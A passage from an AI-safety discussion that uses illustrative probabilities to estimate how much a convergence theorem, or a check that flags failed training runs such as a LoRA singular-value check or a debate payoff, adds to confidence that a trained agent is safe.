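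The theorem matters more if the reward comes from a judge and nobody knows the maximum reward. Suppose the developer is only 50% sure that training has converged, and an agent that has not converged is safe with probability 30%, because the missing reward may come from strategies that the developer wanted it to learn. Certainty about convergence would then add 21 percentage points to the probability that the agent is safe. But the theorem applies with a probability of only 15%, the product of the first two links. If convergence is still 50% likely when the theorem does not apply, the gain is about 3 points. Checking the conditions on the run itself, with measured constants and the actual optimiser, might raise the 15% to 80% and the gain to about 17 points.

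A theorem can deserve nearly the same weight if it provides a check for failed runs. Suppose the check flags 90% of failed runs and 5% of good ones. If it does not flag a run, the probability that the run converged rises from 50% to about 90%, which again adds about 17 points. The singular-value check for LoRA is one such check, and the prover's payoff in debate is another when Bob is strong. A developer can estimate the 90% figure by deliberately causing failures, with bad starting weights or a weakened opponent, and counting how many the check flags.
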